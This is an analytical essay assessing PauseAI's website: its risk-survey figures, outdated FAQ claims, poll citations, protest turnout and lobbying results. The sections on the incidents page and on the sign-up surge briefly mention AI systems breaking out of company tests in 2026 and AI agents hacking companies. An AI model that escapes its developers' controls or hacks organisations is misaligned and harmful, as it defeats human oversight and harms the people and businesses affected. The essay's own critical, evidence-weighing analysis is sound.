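| Group and year | Replies | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, 2020 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
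| Safety researchers, 2021 | 44 (38%) | Much worse future from too little safety research | 20% | 30% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 738 (17%) | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 89 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The 2023 survey is the most recent from AI Impacts with published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports it, and it covered six publication venues instead of two. The 16% figure comes from 1,321 people's answers to one of several wordings of the question. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results on its blog by mid-April 2026.

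Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts answers that it concealed the topic in its invitations, paid people to take part, and asked half of them about everyday harms before it mentioned extinction. These precautions are sensible, but they can't make people good at predicting something that has never happened.

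Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%. To its credit, PauseAI warns in its FAQ that safety researchers may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and that other AI researchers may have chosen theirs because they expected AI to be beneficial.

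The p(doom) list includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, but the FAQ doesn't mention them. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate was 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the median for AI researchers. They are good at judging probabilities, but in the same tournament they badly underestimated AI, giving it only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' estimate is a useful check on the higher figures but doesn't replace them.

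### Would you board the plane?

PauseAI illustrates the 14% figure with an analogy, asking readers whether they would take a test flight in a new aeroplane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing.

The analogy uses the mean, although the typical respondent said 5%. The lower figure does little to weaken the analogy, because no sensible person would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be enough to ground any airliner, since airliners have a fatal accident only about once in several million flights.

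A bigger difference is that engineers can calculate a crash rate from tests and earlier aircraft, and a flight ends within hours. The AI researchers were judging an outcome with no date, after an invention that didn't exist, and most of them don't study the risk. PauseAI says in its FAQ that safety researchers "are the experts on this topic". In a more accurate analogy, a quarter of the engineers would say the plane can't crash, and one in eleven would think a crash at least as likely as not. Before boarding, most passengers would probably want to know why the engineers disagreed. That still favours caution, but it supports investigating the plane more than trusting the number. The passengers might also have a strong reason to fly, since the same researchers gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability than an extremely bad one.

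### Old claims in the FAQ

Some answers in the FAQ of April 2026 date from 2023 or early 2024 and have not aged well.

PauseAI says that neither Google nor Microsoft has spoken publicly about existential risk from AI. Further down, it says that people from both companies signed the May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief scientific officer was one of them. They signed as individuals, so the first claim may once have been defensible. But in April 2025 Google DeepMind discussed existential risks in a long paper on its approach to AI safety. The paper also contradicts the extinction page, where PauseAI said in February 2026 that DeepMind had stated no plan for solving alignment.

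PauseAI also asks whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing to safety if it didn't believe in the risks. OpenAI promised this in July 2023, but only for the computing it had secured by then, and spread over four years. The company dissolved the team meant to use that computing in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to its share. PauseAI would do better to use the broken promise as an example of why companies need outside regulation.

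The claim about the SAT, the American university entrance exam, is the most misleading. PauseAI says that "just three years ago" "we" expected AI to pass it only in 2055, and that AI passed it in April 2023. The forecast, from the prediction website Metaculus, was for "weak AGI", a single system that could do well on the SAT, solve a set of language puzzles, pass a Turing test and finish the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters may have expected AI to pass the SAT decades before it met the other conditions. By PauseAI's own count, GPT-4 met only two of the four. "Three years ago" is also out of date, because as of April 2026 it means April 2023, the month PauseAI gives for AI passing the exam.

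Forecasters moved their date for weak AGI from the 2050s to about 2026, so PauseAI is right that many people underestimated AI. But weak AGI is still far short of superintelligence, or even of a machine that can do most office work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

### Do AI companies promote the fear?

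Some sceptics say that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to win regulations that would burden smaller rivals. PauseAI replies that scientists and activists raised the alarm long before the companies did. It names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, none of whom had AI products to sell. It adds that companies normally play down the risks of what they make.

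The history is broadly right, but PauseAI overstates how late the companies began to discuss existential risk. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it would operate as if the risks were existential, but PauseAI says the company first mentioned existential risk on 22 May 2023. PauseAI also accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of dodging the subject at a Senate hearing by talking about jobs, but the senator had brought up jobs when asking about Altman's old warning.

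The reply never mentions Anthropic, which has become the main target of the charge. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly about the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw this as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a stock-market launch that could value the company at $2 trillion. A company that presents itself as the careful one may well profit from fear, so PauseAI can no longer assume that every business incentive favours keeping quiet about the risk.

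PauseAI would do better to say that a company's warning can be true even if the company gains from it. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, gives a similar warning.

### Has the incidents page kept up?

In March 2026, PauseAI's index included a page called *Incidents of Dangerous AI Behavior*. It is unclear whether PauseAI has since added that summer's breakouts from company tests. Keeping such a page current would be a lot of work. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harm from AI, added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026.

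The examples on PauseAI's page for a Pittsburgh flyer are older and weaker. In one, GPT-4 launched nuclear weapons in a simulated conflict. In another, an AI designed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours, but only because researchers had told it to look for toxic molecules. In a third, people tricked AI-controlled robots into planting pretend explosives. The second and third show how people could misuse AI, which is a real danger but different from losing control of it. The breakouts of 2026 would support PauseAI's main argument much better, because nobody at the companies had intended them.

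## Public support, protests and lobbying: the site's claims and its use

PauseAI believes that most of the public already agrees with it. On 1 January 2026, its *Polls and surveys* page listed two figures, 64% and 69.1%, from surveys two years apart. Only the higher figure is about a pause, though a reader could easily combine the two into a claim that 64% to 69% of Americans support one.

### What the polls asked

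PauseAI's 69.1% is the share of respondents who supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The site credits the figure to the Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys attitudes to AI. The institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* discusses the survey. YouGov (2023) got almost the same result from a much larger sample. On 3 April 2023, within two weeks of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, it asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69% were in favour, 13% were against and 18% didn't know.

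YouGov introduced its question by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", without mentioning that anyone disagreed. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause without this introduction, support was 58%. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults that same April with more neutral wording, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Another 20% were neutral, an answer YouGov hadn't offered, which may explain part of the gap. But supporters outnumbered opponents by five to one in YouGov's poll and only two to one in Rethink's.

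In 2024, PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* included the less flattering result, giving Rethink's figures as 50% to 25%. By January 2026 the page no longer included those figures, though PauseAI still listed more favorable results from 2023. There may be an innocent reason, but a reader of the newer page would think support for a pause was more solid than it is.

The 64% figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The wording doesn't include "pause", but this view is closer to PauseAI's demand than a six-month pause is, because it sets a condition instead of an end date.

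Two other polls covered separate demands. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports on a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults about a pause until stronger regulations are in place. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that commissions polls, asked about a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI.

| Proposal | Pollster and year | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
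| Six-month pause, after a mention of the letter | YouGov, 2023 | 69% | 13% |
| Pause on AI research, more neutral wording | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% |
| Temporary pause until regulations are stronger | Verasight, 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% | – |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 63% | – |
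| Treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | AIPI, by 2024 | 49% | 20% |

More Americans support than oppose each proposal for which both figures are available, so PauseAI is right about which way opinion leans. Its case is weaker if it treats these figures as support for its own treaty. YouGov and Verasight didn't tell people what they might lose from a pause, such as better versions of the chatbots they already use. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, simplifies further by referring to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI".

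Polls from 2026 show that people still want AI to slow down. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% said so in a May Economist/YouGov poll. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), Ipsos found in March that 66% wanted development to slow, but 76% thought people need to keep up with AI's advances. Someone who gives both answers may want more time to adapt and wouldn't necessarily vote for a ban on training.

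It is also unclear how much voters care. AI Impacts reviewed American polls and found that people ranked many other issues above AI, and that their answers depended heavily on how questions were worded. The median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. AI has since become a bigger political issue, but largely because of data centres. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that data centres were dominating the election season, and that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, wanted to pause both their construction and the development of AI models. He won his nomination partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres.

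### Why PauseAI wants constituents

If most people already want AI to slow down, PauseAI needs to explain why governments haven't slowed it. In its *Theory of Change*, as of 7 May 2026, PauseAI blames the race between companies and countries, a lack of urgency, and the difficulty of taking in how bad things could get. It says the "core issue" it is trying to solve is that politicians lack information and haven't emotionally absorbed the danger.

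A month later, da Rui and Fournes gave a different diagnosis. They describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it, but does nothing because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters have written to her about AI. They say they met this problem in Brussels, where MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

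If politicians only lack information, a few good experts could brief them, but if they lack an incentive, PauseAI needs many voters who will remember the issue at an election. The second theory better explains why an organisation would spend its time on volunteers and wouldn't mind if their letters were clumsy. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians judge such letters mainly by their number and the effort behind them.

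They don't expect public pressure to be enough. They also list agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use treaty design, and an organisation able to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI leaves building elite agreement and designing the treaty mostly to experts and policy groups.

A commenter under their post countered that the American administration had banned Anthropic's Fable model although no visible group of voters had asked for it. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that if one president can impose a ban overnight, another can lift it just as easily. This reply is reasonable, since PauseAI wants a lasting treaty.

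Another commenter asked how activism in Britain or France could influence the United States and China, which matter most. PauseAI Global has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is independent. Volunteers from Australia answered that middle powers can propose a deal without either side seeming to give in. That might help in negotiations, but it doesn't create the public support in the United States and China that the theory seems to need.

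### From reader to participant

At the end of the site's FAQ, PauseAI invites readers to write a letter, put up flyers, go to a protest, donate or volunteer. The site also has action guides, a map of local groups and events, and a calendar of protests.

PauseAI tells readers in an older version of its protest guide that even one person can hold a useful protest. It advises organisers to choose a relevant place, make a clear demand, and contact journalists 24 to 48 hours beforehand. They can add a page about the event to the site or ask PauseAI to do it. PauseAI also advises cropping photographs closely to "make it feel more crowded". This is a common publicity technique, but it is a reason to judge turnout by head counts rather than photographs.

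People who would rather write can use the site's Email Builder or Activoice, a newer tool for sending their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia wrote in a comment that he had spent about six hours on his first email, and that when he met a politician's staffer, he heard that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The chapter now shares sample emails, compares replies, and can send an experienced volunteer to a first meeting.

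According to da Rui and Fournes, about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The campaign around the February 2026 AI summit in India involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. A later campaign about jobs led to an estimated 1,000 or more emails in France alone.

These numbers measure activity, and Da Rui and Fournes don't say how many applicants become active, how many politicians reply, or whether any change their position. They admit that newcomers arrive faster than the organisation can take them in, so 200 applications could mean far fewer new volunteers. Before Activoice, PauseAI had no way to count participants in its campaigns. In June 2026 it was still setting up a system to log contacts and responses.

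Others also refer to the site, including *The AI Risk Spectrum* and PauseAI UK, which points to the site's treaty proposal as its main policy goal. Neither reference shows how many people read the site.

### How many people turn up

PauseAI's first protests were very small. Da Rui and Fournes say that only a handful of people came to the first one, in May 2023. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that only he and one other person were at the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). By February 2024, PauseAI had listed fifteen protests, including two that it marked as not officially its own.

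The campaign then spread to more countries. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced events at seven locations in six countries for October 2023. *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), published in TIME, reported protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. PauseAI says that Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined for the Paris summit in February 2025. But protests held in many countries can still be small, and until mid-2025 PauseAI UK's largest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

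The march in London on 28 February 2026 was much bigger, but PauseAI has published different figures for it. In March it wrote in its index of pages that "around 500 people marched". By 16 June its press release gave "more than 300", and da Rui and Fournes gave 300 that month. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* explains the difference. An estimated 300 people were there at the peak, while the co-organiser Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* repeated the organisers' "up to 500" as a figure for the march.

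The higher number may well have been a fair count for the whole day, but it overstated the number of marchers by about two-thirds. PauseAI seems to have corrected it within a few months, and the lower figure still supports its claim to have held the largest AI safety protest up to then. The mistake shows that readers should check the site's turnout figures against an outside report, especially soon after an event.

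In September 2026, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. The sign-ups followed news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning about extinction from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) had argued that talking about extinction may not mobilise the public, since years of prominent warnings had done little to increase interest in regulation. The surge counts against this, but not decisively, because the hacking stories also gave people something concrete to fear.

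PauseAI held another rally on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at around 1,000, but this figure needs to be confirmed by a stronger source. The article also mentions hundreds of demonstrators at a separate march on 5 December, which Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised.

If the figure of 1,000 is right, turnout more than tripled in under nine months, which is faster than PauseAI UK's rough estimate that its protests double in size every seven months. The crowd was still small for a cause that had just gained tens of thousands of sign-ups. At the estimated rate, PauseAI would need almost six years to grow from 1,000 protesters to the million that its British chapter imagines marching on Westminster. In the chapter's scenario, an AI disaster brings most of them out sooner.

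### Does protesting help?

PauseAI's April 2026 FAQ says there is "no evidence" that protests backfire unless they are violent. The older protest guide said there is no such effect. The newer wording is more careful but still wrong.

A commenter on *Explaining the joke pausing is the way* pointed to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. In this set of experiments by psychologists, extreme tactics made people identify less with a movement and support its cause less. The psychologists counted property damage as extreme, but also blocking traffic and inflammatory rhetoric, which need not involve violence. The effect appeared for several causes, including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump.

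This is only a weak objection to PauseAI's own protests, because the group rejects disruptive civil disobedience and mostly holds marches and small demonstrations. The guide tells protesters not to direct their anger at people nearby. But a new organiser who believed the FAQ might conclude that blocking a road can't reduce public support as long as nobody gets hurt. PauseAI should say that peaceful protests can also backfire if they are disruptive enough.

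Even a quiet protest can put off potential allies. One critic in the 2024 discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* called the group's protests "juvenile stunts" that made people who work on AI safety look less serious. When asked for evidence, the critic linked to a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI sucks. This is only one person's reaction, but the people whose endorsement PauseAI most needs may be easily embarrassed.

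Evidence that protest can achieve a pause has to come from other movements. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* studied European protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s because nobody had done significant research on AI protests. The precedent is partly encouraging. The European Union approved no new modified crops for several years after 1998, but American farmers kept planting them. A regional moratorium still helped people who didn't want those crops in their own fields, whereas PauseAI thinks a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

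Da Rui and Fournes see protests mainly as a way to show politicians how many people care. Turnout therefore matters more than it would for a stunt, and a poorly attended march could suggest that few people care.

### Political results

PauseAI's best-known result in Britain is an August 2025 open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which about 60 politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. TIME established that Google hadn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

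The letter may have contributed, since it embarrassed Google over its safety commitments shortly before the company changed its behaviour. But Google had other reasons to cooperate, including its existing relationship with the institute, and da Rui and Fournes don't report anyone at the company crediting the letter. They mention the sequence of events without claiming that the letter caused the change. PauseAI can fairly claim that it persuaded 60 politicians to sign a specific complaint.

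PauseAI also organised the conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI so that developers would face conditional restrictions once their systems passed certain levels of capability. This is the closest thing to a policy result on their list, but it is a suggestion from one politician who already knew the subject very well. In Germany, PauseAI has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement in favour of "red lines" for AI. Da Rui and Fournes report no resulting change in law.

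PauseAI was less careful when it advertised the February march. It asked the heads of AI companies to say they would support a pause if everyone else paused too and independent auditors verified it. On the sign-up page, PauseAI wrote "one down, two to go" and looked forward to "the next win". A chief executive who agrees to this gives up nothing until all his rivals agree, and he may have held that view before anyone protested. Getting him to then lobby for the treaty would be a real win.

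Another commenter under da Rui and Fournes's post asked why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than PauseAI's, and suspected that PauseAI had a poor reputation. Fournes instead credited the institute's greater reach, noting that it spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that some prominent scientists keep their distance from activists to protect their position in the middle. Both explanations are probably partly true.

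### Could it become a movement against AI in general?

Some critics worry that a mass campaign will attract people who simply dislike AI, and that they will eventually change what it stands for. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He said his chapter always brings its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

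A supporter who went on the February march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The supporter also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people who came because of present-day harms had "converged" on a pause at the assembly. According to the supporter, the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march, and people at the assembly just sat at tables and listed their concerns. The website has also broadened its message. In March 2026 it included a page about AI's environmental impact, and PauseAI's summary described this impact as a problem partly because robots consume so much energy.

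Da Rui and Fournes list being seen as Luddites and being pulled away from the mission among the main ways the movement could fail. Their safeguards include the federation's shared rules and revocable licence. They also refuse to ally with groups they expect to encourage violence. One sympathetic commenter added that some public movement about AI is unavoidable, so it is better to have one that focuses on catastrophe than to have only campaigns about jobs or copyright.

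A related worry is that somebody more skilled at politics will take over the public anger that PauseAI helps to organise. For example, AI companies might set up a sham regulator that restricts their competitors and exempts their own research. Da Rui and Fournes answer that a precise demand makes this harder, because supporters can tell when someone has replaced it with a weaker one. This is a good argument for keeping the demand in the group's name, but PauseAI's pages weaken it by differing on when a pause should end.

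The safeguards work best on chapters, which can lose their licence, and less well on partners and people who turn up for a day. PauseAI and Pull the Plug advertised their February protest as the "March Against the Machines", although the name could make PauseAI look anti-technology, which it wants to avoid. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion used the same name for their march in December, whose demands included a halt to data centre expansion.
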